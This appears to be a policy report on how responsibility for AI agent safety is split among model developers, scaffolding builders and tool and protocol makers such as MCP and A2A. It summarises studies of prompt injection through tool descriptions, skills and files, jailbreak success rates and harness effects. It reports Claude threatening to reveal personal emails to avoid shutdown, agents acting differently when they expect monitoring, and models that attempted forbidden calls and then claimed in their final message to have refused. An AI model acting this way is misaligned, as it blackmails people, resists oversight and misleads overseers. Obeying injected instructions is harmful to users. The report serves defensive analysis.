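Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that people expect too much of the model. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal's email tricks someone into giving up a password or opening a dangerous file. The text of the email may be harmless, because the link or attachment, and who sends it to whom, are what make it phishing. A model asked for a persuasive email can't tell whether it is for marketing or fraud. Accepting all such requests helps criminals, but refusing them would make the model useless to honest marketers. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse should mostly be outside the model, for instance in the filters email services already run.

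They were writing mainly about models that produce text, but an agent often has more context. If the same agent writes an email, attaches the file and sends it to a list of strangers, it has much more evidence of fraud than a model that only writes the text. This context reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a criminal can give each step to a different agent or lie about the purpose.

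*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude ran a vending machine in Anthropic's office and lost money. A later version, with improved models and better oversight tools, did substantially better there. When the same system moved to the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, it lost over 1,000 dollars and gave away a PlayStation 5. Both offices had the same system, so the model alone can't explain the difference. The most likely explanation is the people using it, since journalists presumably had more reason to see what they could get away with.

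Gardhouse and colleagues accept that a model developer cannot fully anticipate risks that appear only when someone combines the model with particular scaffolding, tools and data. The EU's voluntary code of practice for model developers partly addresses this by having developers evaluate models with tools or scaffolding attached. But Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that some risks, such as reproducing sensitive training data and generating prohibited content, are better handled in the model. They write that preventing these risks there is more reliable than requiring every builder to add overlapping safeguards.

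They don't offer a measurement to support this, but their reasoning is convincing for these two risks. The model developer is in the best position to know what was in the training data, while a builder filtering out leaked personal details would have to guess what to look for. Some content is also harmful no matter who asks for it or why, so the model can refuse without context. And if every builder writes a separate filter for the same dangerous content, an attacker only has to find the weakest one.

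So the two arguments are mostly about different risks. The model is the better place for a safeguard when the harm hardly depends on context, or when the cause lies in the training. This covers help with weapons of mass destruction, sexual material involving children and leaks of training data. It also covers an agent's own tendency to pursue a goal by unacceptable means. In another Anthropic experiment that Gardhouse and colleagues describe, Claude worked in a simulated company and found emails about a plan to shut it down. It threatened to reveal personal information from the emails unless the company cancelled the plan. A builder could limit the damage by keeping the agent out of the mailbox, but it couldn't retrain Claude. It might not discover the problem by testing either, since some agents behave differently when they seem to expect monitoring. (Open weights weaken the case for relying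 on the model even here, because someone who wants dangerous help can remove the refusals.)

Someone closer to the work than the model developer has to deal with phishing, most other fraud, and mistakes about who may do what within an organisation. A transfer of 50,000 dollars may be routine for the finance director but theft for an intern, and the model developer has no way of knowing which of them is making the request. The developer also can't know which files an agent should be able to open.

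The model developer can only partly settle how agents handle prompt injection and misunderstood requests. It can't know what is in a particular user's inbox, but it can train the model to notice possible problems and ask about them. In an example from the new Model Spec, quoted by thezvi, a user asks for chicken pad thai, and the available context includes an old order confirmation that mentions her severe peanut allergy. The model should bring up the allergy and ask before ordering, rather than ignore it or silently pass it on to the restaurant. Thezvi thinks many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach the model much about hard cases. Even a well-trained model could ask about the allergy only if it had access to the old order, which depends on how someone else has set up the agent.

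## What do the builders of scaffolding decide, and how much does it matter?

The agent builder makes many choices about what the model receives and what happens to its tool calls, mostly before any deployer or user has seen the product. In most products, for example, the builder decides whether the model receives an old order that mentions a peanut allergy.

### From standing instructions to the stop button

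The text the model receives usually opens with standing instructions. In an agent made from one of Breeze's templates, HubSpot and the customer each write part of these instructions.

The builder also decides what the agent remembers. A model retains nothing from one call to the next, so the scaffolding has to resend whatever the model still needs, and the builder chooses what to store and what to drop once the text gets too long. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) lists plain text files, searchable notes and databases as possible stores. A builder can also use compaction, which replaces older parts of the text with a summary. OpenAI offers this as a setting to companies that build on its models. But a summary can omit something important. If the employee said at the start to leave out the client dinner and the summary doesn't mention this, the agent may claim for the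 dinner.

The tools that builders give an agent limit what its mistakes can affect. Breeze works mainly on a company's internal databases and business tools, which Staufer and colleagues describe as a natural sandbox. Claude Code can edit files and run terminal commands, so it can do most of what a person can do at that computer.

Builders also choose which actions need approval. ChatGPT Agent asks before sensitive steps such as a checkout, while Comet works on its own once the user has given it a task. Three of the coding agents in the Index ask before they edit files or run commands. Four agents, described as browser agents, ask only at high-risk steps such as logins and payments.

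ChatGPT Agent's sandbox is a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts. It has its own browser and a terminal with limited network access. Staufer and colleagues found no documented sandbox for Comet.

How long an agent runs varies a lot. In ordinary chat, Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT carry out one set of actions and then wait for the next message. Other scaffolding keeps sending the model back to work until it has met a goal. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* lists limits on processing time, memory and elapsed time as parts of a harness. Such limits cap the cost of a run that is making no progress.

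Some agents start other agents. Claude Code can hand parts of a task to copies of Claude that work in parallel, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the work harder for users to follow and steer. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes Arcgentica, scaffolding from Symbolica AI in which the top-level agent delegates all interaction with the environment to subagents, which return compressed summaries. This limits how much text the top-level agent has to process, but if a subagent leaves a mistake out of its summary, the top-level agent has no record of it.

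An agent's logging and stop controls determine what people can do during and after a run. Ten of the 30 agents in the Index provide detailed traces of their actions with visible reasoning, and six show only summarised reasoning. Twenty have a documented way to pause or stop them. Four have no documented stop option: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. On some enterprise platforms, customers can stop an agent only by stopping all their agents at once or withdrawing the deployment.

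### A request in a prompt and a limit in code

Suppose the builder wants the employee to confirm every claim over 100 dollars. It can say so in the standing instructions, or it can write code that reads the amount in each tool call and holds any call over 100 dollars until she clicks "confirm".

The sentence works only if the model follows it, and the model also reads a lot of other text, which may include an invoice with conflicting instructions. The code works whatever the model has read, as long as the agent has no other way to reach the expense system.

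Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested both approaches on six frontier models, with mock tools from six fields such as finance and law. They ran 17,420 trials, most of them with jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get round a model's refusals. To the end of the standing instructions they added either nothing, a reminder to check that each action was authorised, or encouragement to use every tool. Depending on the ending, the share of runs without a forbidden tool call changed by 21 percentage points for the steadiest model and by 57 for the most sensitive. A builder can therefore greatly change how safe its agent is by changing a few sentences.

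But the reminder wasn't reliable. In 219 runs that included it, the model attempted the forbidden action and then refused the request in its final message. Someone who read only that message would have thought the model never attempted the action.

Cartagena and Teixeira also tried code that blocked forbidden calls and removed personal information from the tools' answers. Leaks of personal information fell for all six models, but the models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before. The code limited the damage without changing the model's tendency, so a builder that later removes the block should expect the old behaviour to return. (These rates say little about ordinary use, since most of the trials were deliberate attempts to get the model to misbehave.)

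Code can enforce only rules that a program can check. It can compare an amount with 100 dollars, but it can't easily tell whether a dinner was for business. It can also miss harm that is spread over several calls. If the rule checks each claim separately, a 212-dollar hotel bill gets through when it is split into three smaller claims. Cartagena and Teixeira cite research in which sequences of individually harmless calls produced a harmful result more than 90% of the time. The builder still needs the model's judgement for cases like these, but it makes little sense to rely on it for a limit that ten lines of code could enforce.

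### Five levels of autonomy

Several of these choices together determine how much the agent does without a person. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents into five levels by the user's remaining role. It illustrates them with one agent that has the same model, tools and computer at every level. The user asks the agent for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

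| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests searches and summarises reports on request |
| L2 | Collaborator | User and agent share the plan and the work; the user can take over any part |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent plans and works, but asks for the user's views; the user can request changes but not take over |
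| L4 | Approver | The agent involves the user only when it needs a password, is stuck or reaches an action that requires consent |
| L5 | Observer | The agent does everything; the user can read the log and switch the agent off |

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separable from capability, because the same model could work at any of the five levels. They also distinguish autonomy from what they call agency, which depends partly on the agent's tools. For example, an agent that has only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has little agency and a lot of autonomy.

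Their example is a set of sketches, not an experiment, but it shows that a builder can hold a capable agent to a low level of autonomy. Giving a weak agent a high level of autonomy is harder. A builder can remove every approval step from an agent with a weak model, but the agent will then fail unsupervised at anything difficult. This leaves some room for the contrasting view of Morris and colleagues (2023), as summarised in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), that higher levels of autonomy become achievable as AI becomes more capable.

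The test that Feng and colleagues propose also mixes the two. An evaluator runs the agent without help, then adds help until the agent reaches a set success rate. The least help it needed determines its level. With a better model, the agent would need less help, so its measured autonomy would rise even if the builder hadn't changed the scaffolding.

A level can also misrepresent how much a person is involved. Feng and colleagues point out that an L4 agent is about as risky as an L5 agent if it needs only a simple approval to go ahead. They also allow the "user" to be another AI agent, so a subagent could be classed as L4 because its parent agent approves its actions, with no person involved.

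*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the scheme for agents that companies build themselves, and traces the idea to a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment.

### What the Index found

Staufer, Feng and colleagues applied the levels to the 30 products in their Index. Chat assistants mostly operate at L1 to L3, although their "deep research" modes can reach L5. Browser agents operate at L4 to L5. On enterprise platforms, people make most of the decisions while designing an agent. Once deployed, however, the agent often runs at L3 to L5, and an incoming email or a database change can trigger it.

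At L5, as Feng and colleagues define it, the user's only control is the off switch. Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n can run without human involvement once a customer has deployed them, and all three are among the four products with no documented stop option.

Nine of the 30 products have a documented sandbox or similar isolation, and most of these are coding or browser agents. Of the 30, nine have no documented guardrails at all. Seven of the 13 enterprise products have documented guardrails that customers can set up, but no documented sandbox. Some products may have undocumented sandboxes, which would protect people just as well, but a company choosing an agent can't rely on a safeguard it doesn't know about.

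### One model, two scores

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much scaffolding can affect capability. The benchmark puts a model in unfamiliar game environments, where it has to work out how things behave. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported in September 2026 that the model scored 62.7% with the organisation's Standard harness and 99.9% with another, the Provider Adapter. Testing cost about $26,000 with the Standard harness and about $19,000 with the Provider Adapter.

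The main difference is memory. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward notes it chooses to keep. *When the harness decides success* (2026), which uses a close copy of this harness, explains that the scaffolding sends earlier turns back as visible text, without the model's reasoning, and drops the oldest turns when the text gets too long. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form outsiders can't read, and uses compaction for long conversations. If the model works out early in a game that a switch opens a door, it may have to work this out again later with the Standard harness unless it made a note.

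OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The two settings were compaction and the retention of reasoning.

It isn't clear how much of Astra's gain came from retaining reasoning and how much came from compaction. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra still scored 96.7% with the Adapter when its reasoning effort was set to "none". That setting should leave little reasoning to retain, so compaction may have contributed more. *When the harness decides success* tries to separate the two effects by running Gemini 3.8 Flash in four configurations. But its four games were chosen partly because their published scores differed by at least 20 points, so it can't show how large the gap usually is.

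The comparison shows that a change in scaffolding can raise the same trained model's test score by 37 points at a lower cost, but not that scaffolding matters more than the model. Many reports set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, but TNW points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. When both models use that harness, the gap between them is 55 points, which is larger than the 37-point gap between Astra's two scores.

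The result may not carry over to other work either. A player that forgets a discovery has to make it again, whereas an expense agent can look up a claim in the expense system. The result also depends on both OpenAI and the builder. An independent builder can switch on the retention of reasoning but couldn't easily create that feature itself, because it can't read the reasoning.

### One model, different safety

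The evidence on safety is recent and limited. Most of it comes from experiments that use mock tools and either deliberately harmful requests or hidden attacks, so it is a better guide to how far scaffolding can change an agent's behaviour than to how often agents go wrong in practice.

Giving a model tools can be enough to change its behaviour. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on matched harmful requests, with and without tools, using 384 sets of requests per model. When tools were available, the models made unsafe tool calls for between 10% and 52% of the requests they refused in chat, depending on the model. Command R 7B had the lowest rate, but it looks safer than it is because it rarely called a tool in response to a harmful request. Every call it did make was unsafe.

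A safety reminder in the standing instructions helped some models more than others, reducing the share from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B but only from 25% to 23% for Mistral 7B. The comparison is imperfect because the versions with tools also name specific tools, so the wording changes too. The models are also small by current standards.

*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found the same gap between words and actions in open-weight models. It also found that training a model to refuse in text sometimes made it refuse to call the tool, though one model also made fewer harmless calls after this training. So the model developer may be able to close part of the gap.

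*HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) compared whole scaffolding packages by running four models on each of three open-source agents (OpenClaw, Nanobot and Hermes). Each of its 128 cases combined a harmless task with a malicious instruction hidden in something the agent had to process, such as a message or a configuration file, and every case was run three times. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the attack succeeded, with averages calculated from the paper's figures.

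| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0 | 37.3 | 65.4 | 52.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7 | 12.6 | 23.8 | 30.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9 | 55.2 | 65.6 | 67.2 |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2 | 26.8 | 14.8 | 24.3 |
| Average | 55.2 | 33.0 | 42.4 | 43.5 |

Attacks on GLM-5.2 succeeded more than four times as often on OpenClaw as on Nanobot. The model completed at least 92% of its tasks on all three agents, so Nanobot didn't achieve this by getting much less done. (With DeepSeek's model it did get less done: 80% of tasks, against 94.5% on OpenClaw.)

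Noticing an attack didn't always prevent it. MiniMax M3 on OpenClaw identified a risk in 98% of runs, but the attack still succeeded in 31%. These warnings could have triggered an approval step or a block in the code.

Bai and colleagues suspect that the three agents differ in how they tell the model where a text came from and what it may do, but they didn't isolate the cause. They used a March 2026 version of OpenClaw, which predates the 2.0 release. Another AI model graded the runs, and its grades for whether an attack succeeded matched fixed checks in about 90% of a sample.

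The model seems to have mattered more than the scaffolding. The averages for the best and worst models are 43 points apart, compared with 22 points for the best and worst scaffolding. *Trojan Horse* (2026) similarly found that swapping a coding agent's model changed its security more than swapping its harness. It advises developers to choose a model for its safety before they choose an agent for its tools. This still leaves a lot to builders that rent their models, since they choose which model to use.

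*AgentHazard* (2026) likewise found that the same model's safety varied substantially between agent frameworks. Comparisons between finished products are harder to interpret. In *HarnessSafe* (2026), for example, Codex runs on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Code on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a difference between them could come from the model or the scaffolding.

The largest of these studies, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), found smaller effects. It compared six models with and without three kinds of scaffolding, and analysed 60,112 answers. Gringras registered his main hypotheses in advance. Letting the model reason and use simple tools in a loop changed measured safety by less than two points on average, as did having a second copy of the model criticise the answer. Splitting each question into parts for separate workers lowered measured safety by 7.3 points.

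Much of that drop may come from the test itself. Most questions were multiple choice, and splitting usually removed the answer options before the workers saw the question. The averages also combine opposite effects. On questions that tested whether a model would flatter the user's opinions, splitting made Claude Opus 4.6 worse by 16.8 points and Llama 4 better by 18.8.

Gringras's small average differences don't really conflict with the large differences in *HarnessRisk*, because the scaffolding he tested had much less to control. It mostly changed how a model arrived at an answer, and it had no access to outside services. In *HarnessRisk*, Bai and colleagues tested agents that could change settings, send messages and make mock payments.

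Builders can also add safeguards to the scaffolding. *SafeHarness* (2026) reports that doing so cut the share of unsafe runs by about 19 to 24 percentage points with the model unchanged. Its developers were testing their own system, so an independent test might find a smaller benefit.

### Will better models make scaffolding unnecessary?

Someone might object that scaffolding only compensates for weak models, so builders can remove more of it with each new model and the experiments above will soon be out of date.

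The Standard harness for ARC-AGI-3 instructs the model to take notes. The Provider Adapter has no such instruction and does better, but it still provides memory, using features that the model's developer designed in place of the notes. Part of the scaffolding builder's work has therefore moved to the model's developer.

*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) provides the best safety evidence for the objection. It put 50 harmful chemistry requests to four GPT models, alone and inside five scientific agents. One of the agents, DrugAgent, raised the share of requests that GPT-5.2 complied with from 2% to 72%. The increase was 46 percentage points with GPT-5.5, 18 with GPT-5.6-Luna and zero with GPT-6-Luna. None of the other four agents made GPT-6-Luna more compliant with plain requests. These results are what we would expect if the objection is right,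 but they don't prove a trend, because the models may differ in more than age.

The results were different when Lee and colleagues used a more persistent attack, which rewords each request in response to the model's previous answers. It succeeded for 2% of requests against GPT-6-Luna alone, but for 8% to 30% when the model was inside one of the agents. Scaffolding therefore affected the newest model much less than its predecessors, but the effect was still substantial.

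The objection is more convincing for scaffolding that helps a model do its work than for scaffolding that limits what it may do. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* defines a harness as a system for giving the model exactly the context it needs, and says that all its components ultimately serve this purpose. If so, a model that managed its own context well enough could replace most of the harness. This may be true of notes and summaries, but it is hard to see how it could be true of an approval step, which exists because the employer wants a person to authorise a payment, however capable the model is.

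Claude Code's Plan Mode lets users approve a whole plan at once. Anthropic introduced it because of how users responded to repeated approval prompts, not because Claude no longer needed supervision. Users can still intervene while the agent works. In its other products, Anthropic kept the settings that let users block particular actions.

Better models may make the limits more important, since they give builders a reason to move an agent from L3 to L4 or L5. The builder then has fewer chances to catch a mistake before it takes effect, and can't assume that its old safety results still apply. Lee and colleagues recommend testing the whole agent again whenever the model, instructions, tools or the way they work together change. In *HarnessRisk*, GLM-5.2 was the safest of the four models on Nanobot, but on OpenClaw attacks succeeded much less often against MiniMax M3 than against GLM-5.2.

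## What do the makers of tools and protocols decide?

When the expense agent submits a claim, its scaffolding sends the request to a system that another company runs. That company decides whether the claim goes through, whose access rights apply, and whether anyone can withdraw it afterwards. The protocol between the scaffolding and that system defines the form of the exchange and some of each side's duties.

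### How a tool reaches an agent

Under MCP, the tool provider writes a program called a server, which offers one or more tools. The scaffolding contains a matching program, the client.

Suppose the vendor of the expense system offers a server. The client requests a list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, plain-language description and accepted inputs. The model uses the descriptions to pick a tool, say `submit_claim`, and the client sends the call. The server carries out the call with a credential, such as a login or access token, that determines what the expense system will allow.

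Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification of 28 July 2026, sets the rules for this exchange. The specification uses MUST for requirements and SHOULD for recommendations.

| Step | Who could add a check | What the specification requires | What it only recommends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The server announces its tools | The tool provider can leave out tools that the caller has no right to use; the deployer can approve a fixed list | Clients must treat optional labels about a tool's behaviour as untrusted, unless they trust the server | Applications should show which tools the model can use |
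| The model chooses a tool | The model developer, through training; the agent builder, through instructions | No check at this step | A human in the loop "with the ability to deny tool invocations" |
| The client sends the call | The agent builder, with an approval step; the deployer, with a filter on its network | No approval step | Clients should ask users to confirm sensitive operations, and show them the inputs first |
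| The server acts | The tool provider | Servers must "validate all tool inputs", "implement proper access controls" and limit how often clients can call | No further check |
| The result comes back | The tool provider and the agent builder | Servers must "sanitize tool outputs" | Clients should validate results before the model receives them, and keep a log |

Most of the requirements apply to servers, while the safeguards that involve a person are nearly all recommendations to clients. An agent builder can therefore leave out approval steps and still comply. The previous edition of the specification, Model Context Protocol (2025), included the principle that users "must explicitly consent to and understand all data access and operations". The "must" is in lower case, so it is not a formal requirement, and it is hard to see how software could check whether a user has understood an operation.

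The requirements on servers are also fairly loose. Every server must have "proper" access controls, but in practice its provider decides what counts as proper.

Tool providers have some influence over the model because it relies on their descriptions to choose a tool. If a provider describes `submit_claim` as the right tool for every receipt, the agent will probably submit more claims. A dishonest provider could hide an instruction in the description, which would work as a prompt injection. Clients have to distrust optional labels, such as one that marks a tool as read-only, but they can't withhold the description, since the model needs it to use the tool.

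A server may change its tools after a deployer has approved them. It should notify clients that have subscribed to such changes, but *Tools* doesn't require those clients to seek approval again. Two servers may also each offer a tool called `search`, and the servers' names may not be unique, so the client has to tell the tools apart.

### What only the tool provider can decide

The specification's examples include a narrow tool and a broad one. `get_weather` takes a city or postcode and returns the weather. `execute_sql` takes any query in SQL, the standard language for databases, and runs it on a Google database.

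The worst mistake a model can make with `get_weather` is to ask about the wrong place. With `execute_sql`, the model can look up one row or delete a whole table, depending on the query it writes and on what the credential allows. An approval step is of little use to someone who can't read SQL, and a rule in the scaffolding would have to interpret each query. A provider that offers only the broad tool leaves everyone else with a harder job. (It also saves itself the work of writing a separate tool for every task, which is probably why broad tools are common.)

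Credentials can be narrow or broad too. Arcade, which sells software for connecting agents to tools, gives the example of an agent that fetches a failing code change from GitHub and posts a summary to a Slack channel. Arcade recommends that the agent use the token of the engineer who started the task rather than a shared account "with keys to everything". In the expense case, the employee's token might let the agent see and file only her claims. A shared account might let it change everyone's, so an invoice with a hidden instruction could do far more damage.

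A personal token can still be broad, as when the finance director's token covers every payment in the company. The vendor can help by offering separate permissions for each action, so that a token may allow submitting claims but not approving them. MCP allows a server to list only the tools that the caller's permissions cover, so it need not offer `submit_claim` to an agent with a read-only token. If the vendor issues only full-access keys, the employer can put its own filter in front of the system but can't narrow the keys themselves.

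MCP's early rules, in the March 2025 edition (Model Context Protocol, 2025), made authorisation optional. Servers that used the standard method for running tools on the agent's own computer were supposed to take credentials from that computer's environment. This arrangement is convenient, but it gives the tool whatever rights the stored credential carries.

A tool provider can also require confirmation itself. Under the July 2026 specification, a server can respond to a call by asking for more information before it finishes. TinyFish's *The protocol learned to stop and ask* describes this as MCP's first built-in way to pause during an action rather than before it. The expense vendor could use it to hold every hotel claim above the nightly cap, even if the agent's builder left out approval steps.

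This safeguard still depends on the client passing the question to a person. The answer the server receives doesn't alone prove that a human gave it. A vendor that wanted better evidence could send the request to the employee's phone instead.

Another problem is that a carelessly built server might file the same claim twice, because the client resumes by sending the original call again with the answer attached. TinyFish cites May 2026 guidance from the US National Security Agency that MCP does not directly enforce protection against repeated requests. Each provider has to build that protection into its own service.

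Providers can also make mistakes less damaging. If the expense system keeps deleted claims for 30 days, the employer can recover them regardless of which model or user made the error. An agent builder could achieve the same thing only by copying the data before every deletion. *Tools* doesn't require any action to be reversible.

The provider also decides what its service records. Clients should log tool calls, but these logs show what the agent requested, which may differ from what the expense system did. What the provider's log shows also depends on which credentials the agents use. If they all share one account, every claim may appear under the same name, and the employer will struggle to find out who started which task.

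Finally, the provider can make it easier for others to add checks. MCP lets a server mark certain inputs, which the client copies into the header of a web request. If the vendor marked the amount of each claim in whole dollars, the employer's network filter could stop anything over 100 dollars without opening the body of the request. The provider shouldn't mark passwords or personal information this way, because equipment along the route can read the header.

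### Who governs the protocols

Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). In December 2025, the Agentic AI Foundation announced its launch, with MCP as one of its first projects (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). By the end of that month, 20 of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined supported MCP.

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol for connecting agents to each other. An agent publishes a "card" that describes what it can do and how to reach it, and other agents can use the card to find it and delegate tasks to it. The employee's expense agent might, for example, ask a hotel chain's agent for a missing invoice. According to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026), the appeal is that businesses would no longer have to build a separate connection for each pair of products.

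Google launched A2A in April 2025 and handed it to the Linux Foundation two months later. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), the project moved to the same foundation as MCP in August 2026 and has the backing of more than 150 organisations. Among finished products, Staufer and colleagues found support for A2A in only six of the 30 agents they studied, but they counted before its first stable version was released in March 2026. That version added digital signatures, which can show who published an agent's card but not whether the agent works as the card describes.

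The two protocols have quite different voting rules. The table gives MCP's as of December 2026 and A2A's as of March 2026, before its move.

| Body | What it decides | Who has a vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MCP's Lead Maintainers | Can veto any decision about MCP; appoint and remove Core Maintainers | David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky |
| MCP's Core Maintainers | Which changes enter the specification | The two Lead Maintainers and six other people |
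| A2A's Technical Steering Committee | A2A's technical direction | Google, Microsoft, Cisco, Amazon Web Services, Salesforce, ServiceNow, SAP and IBM, with one vote each |
| The foundation's Technical Committee | Requirements for new projects, and review of proposals | One representative each from Anthropic (chair), Microsoft (co-chair), Block, OpenAI, Google, Cloudflare, Bloomberg and Amazon Web Services |

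Under the governance rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), seats belong to individuals, who keep them if they change employer, and no company has a vote. Anyone can propose a change to the specification. A working group or the Core Maintainers can then sponsor the proposal for formal review, and the Core Maintainers decide whether to accept it.

Companies still influence the protocol through their employees. Model Context Protocol (2026) announced in April that Delimarsky, who works for Anthropic, would become a Lead Maintainer and Clare Liguori of Amazon Web Services a Core Maintainer. Nick Cooper, another Core Maintainer, works for OpenAI, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Governing Board* page. Anthropic has given the protocol away, but at least one of its employees can block any change to it.

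The other maintainers can't vote this veto away. Only Lead Maintainers can propose changes to the governance rules, and Model Context Protocol's *Contributor ladder* gives them the role for life. The foundation's board can't remove the veto either, at least on paper. Model Context Protocol's *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation* gives the board control over budgets and which projects to admit, but leaves each project "full autonomy" over its technical direction. Lead Maintainers are expected to explain their reasons publicly. The specification has an open licence, so dissatisfied companies could develop their own version, but it would be of little use unless many tool providers and agent builders moved with them.

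Agent2Agent gives companies their votes directly. Half of the committee's eight members must be present for a meeting, and a majority of those present decides, so three companies can settle a question if only four attend. The committee was due to choose a permanent system about 18 months after the project began. *Google Cloud donates A2A to Linux Foundation* (Surapaneni, Segal and Vakoc, 2025) dates the project's formation to June 2025, so the new system should take effect around the end of 2026.

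When it announced A2A's move, the foundation claimed that its projects are "governed in the same way and in the same place". They are in the same place, but they don't appear to be governed in the same way, since one protocol has two leaders for life and another had eight company seats a few months earlier. The foundation is more convincing when it argues that neutral governance gives direct competitors less reason to fear that one of them will change a shared protocol to suit its own products. But none of these bodies reserves a seat for users or for people affected by an agent's actions, and most of the voting companies sell models, cloud services or software for agents.

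Changes to MCP will also take a while to arrive. In November, Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) set out a schedule of two releases a year, with the next on 30 March 2027. Proposals have to be final two and a half months before a release. A new approval requirement that just missed that deadline would wait about eight and a half months for the following release. Critical security fixes can go in later, with a vote of all the Core Maintainers. After a release, builders and tool providers still have to update their own software before anyone benefits.

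### Should the protocol fix a risky default?

In January 2026 the security company OX Security asked Anthropic to change the default way MCP software starts tools on the computer where it runs. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* argues that the default could let attackers take control of affected systems, and calls it "an architectural design decision" rather than a traditional coding error. OX Security recommended a fix at the source, which it believed would have protected millions of downstream users.

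According to OX, Anthropic declined and called the behaviour "expected". flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post critical of Anthropic, quotes the start of the company's reply, in which Anthropic describes the behaviour as an explicit part of MCP's method for connecting to local tools. Both quotations are short and come through critics, so they may not represent Anthropic's reasons fairly. The case for its position is presumably that this method is meant to start programs, and only each product's developer knows which programs it should be allowed to start.

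OX answers that too many developers would have to get this right separately. SecurityWeek reported that the firm's work led to more than 30 accepted disclosures and more than ten patches for serious vulnerabilities, but that the underlying design remained. Flyingpenguin adds the example of Flowise, a maker of agent software whose own filter didn't work.

The number of people the default endangers is less clear. OX's headline refers to over 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 servers. Flyingpenguin lists 73 million downloads for Anthropic's own code library, 57 million for LiteLLM and 22 million for FastMCP, which add up to 152 million. If OX's download figure comes from this sum, it probably counts some installations more than once, because LiteLLM and FastMCP depend on Anthropic's library. OX confirmed 7,374 vulnerable public servers, less than 4% of the 200,000. Smimite, who develops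 an MCP server, audited it in response to OX's report. In *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory*, he says the report is worth reading but its technical finding is narrower than the headline suggests.

Even if the headline is exaggerated, the case for changing the default is fairly strong. Developers who need the current behaviour could switch it on, and those who have never thought about the problem would get the safer setting. This wouldn't help developers who switch it on carelessly, so Anthropic is right that each product's developer is partly responsible. But the patches show that a number of developers hadn't done their part.

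OX took its request to Anthropic a month after the company had given MCP to the foundation. The maintainers formally decide on changes to the specification, but OX saw Anthropic as the party that could fix the problem for everyone.

### Who vets an add-on?

A marketplace adds another party between the tool's maker and the deployer. Its operator decides who can publish, whether anyone inspects an add-on before it is listed, and how quickly a bad one is removed.

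Malicious skills were among the problems with OpenClaw that Help Net Security listed in February 2026. A skill can contain instructions for the model as well as code, so a scan that checks only for harmful code may miss a sentence that tells the agent to send files to a stranger. If the skill runs on the user's own computer, it may also reach anything there that the agent can reach. A provider's limits on a remote service, such as a token that covers only one person's claims, don't help much in that case.

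Removing a skill from a marketplace stops new users from finding it, but may not remove the copies people have already installed. The operator may not know who has them. OpenClaw's new way to discover installed skills should help users clean up their own copies.

MCP's governance doesn't fill this gap. The Agentic AI Foundation's Technical Committee reviews projects that want to join the foundation, not the servers that companies and hobbyists write. MCP requires clients to distrust a server's labels unless they trust the server, but it doesn't specify who should decide which servers to trust. A large employer can have its security staff review each server or restrict employees to an approved list. A freelancer can usually judge a server only by its listing, its author's reputation and perhaps its code.

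### Websites that never agreed to be tools

A company that writes an MCP server has decided to let agents use its service. Many website owners have made no such decision, but an agent with a browser can use their sites anyway. A shop's checkout page works much like a tool for the agent, although the shop designed it for people.

The oldest way for a website to turn away automated visitors is robots.txt, a public file that lists the parts of the site they should avoid. It was meant for programs that visit huge numbers of pages, such as search-engine crawlers, and obeying it is voluntary. People disagree about whether it should apply to an agent that opens one page at a user's request, and a similar question is central to Amazon's complaint against Perplexity.

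A website also needs to recognise an agent before it can treat it differently from a human visitor. Staufer and colleagues found that, by default, most agents in their Index don't disclose to users or third parties that they are AI. ChatGPT Agent, which signs its requests, is an exception. An agent inside the user's own browser can be much harder to recognise, because it may share her internet address and be logged in to her accounts, so its requests can look the same as hers.

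This weakens the airline's safeguard in the example of the unwanted ticket to Japan, because the airline can't apply a rule meant only for agents if it can't tell that an agent is buying. It could ask every customer for the extra confirmation, but that would annoy people who book their own flights.

Agent builders have a reason not to identify their agents to websites. A website that can recognise an agent can also block it, and some will do so for commercial reasons, for instance because an agent doesn't look at advertisements. If a builder identifies its agent honestly, the agent may work on fewer sites than a competitor's. This may be part of why signed requests are so rare, although builders may also have had no demand for them. A signature identifies the product but doesn't show what the user has authorised it to buy.

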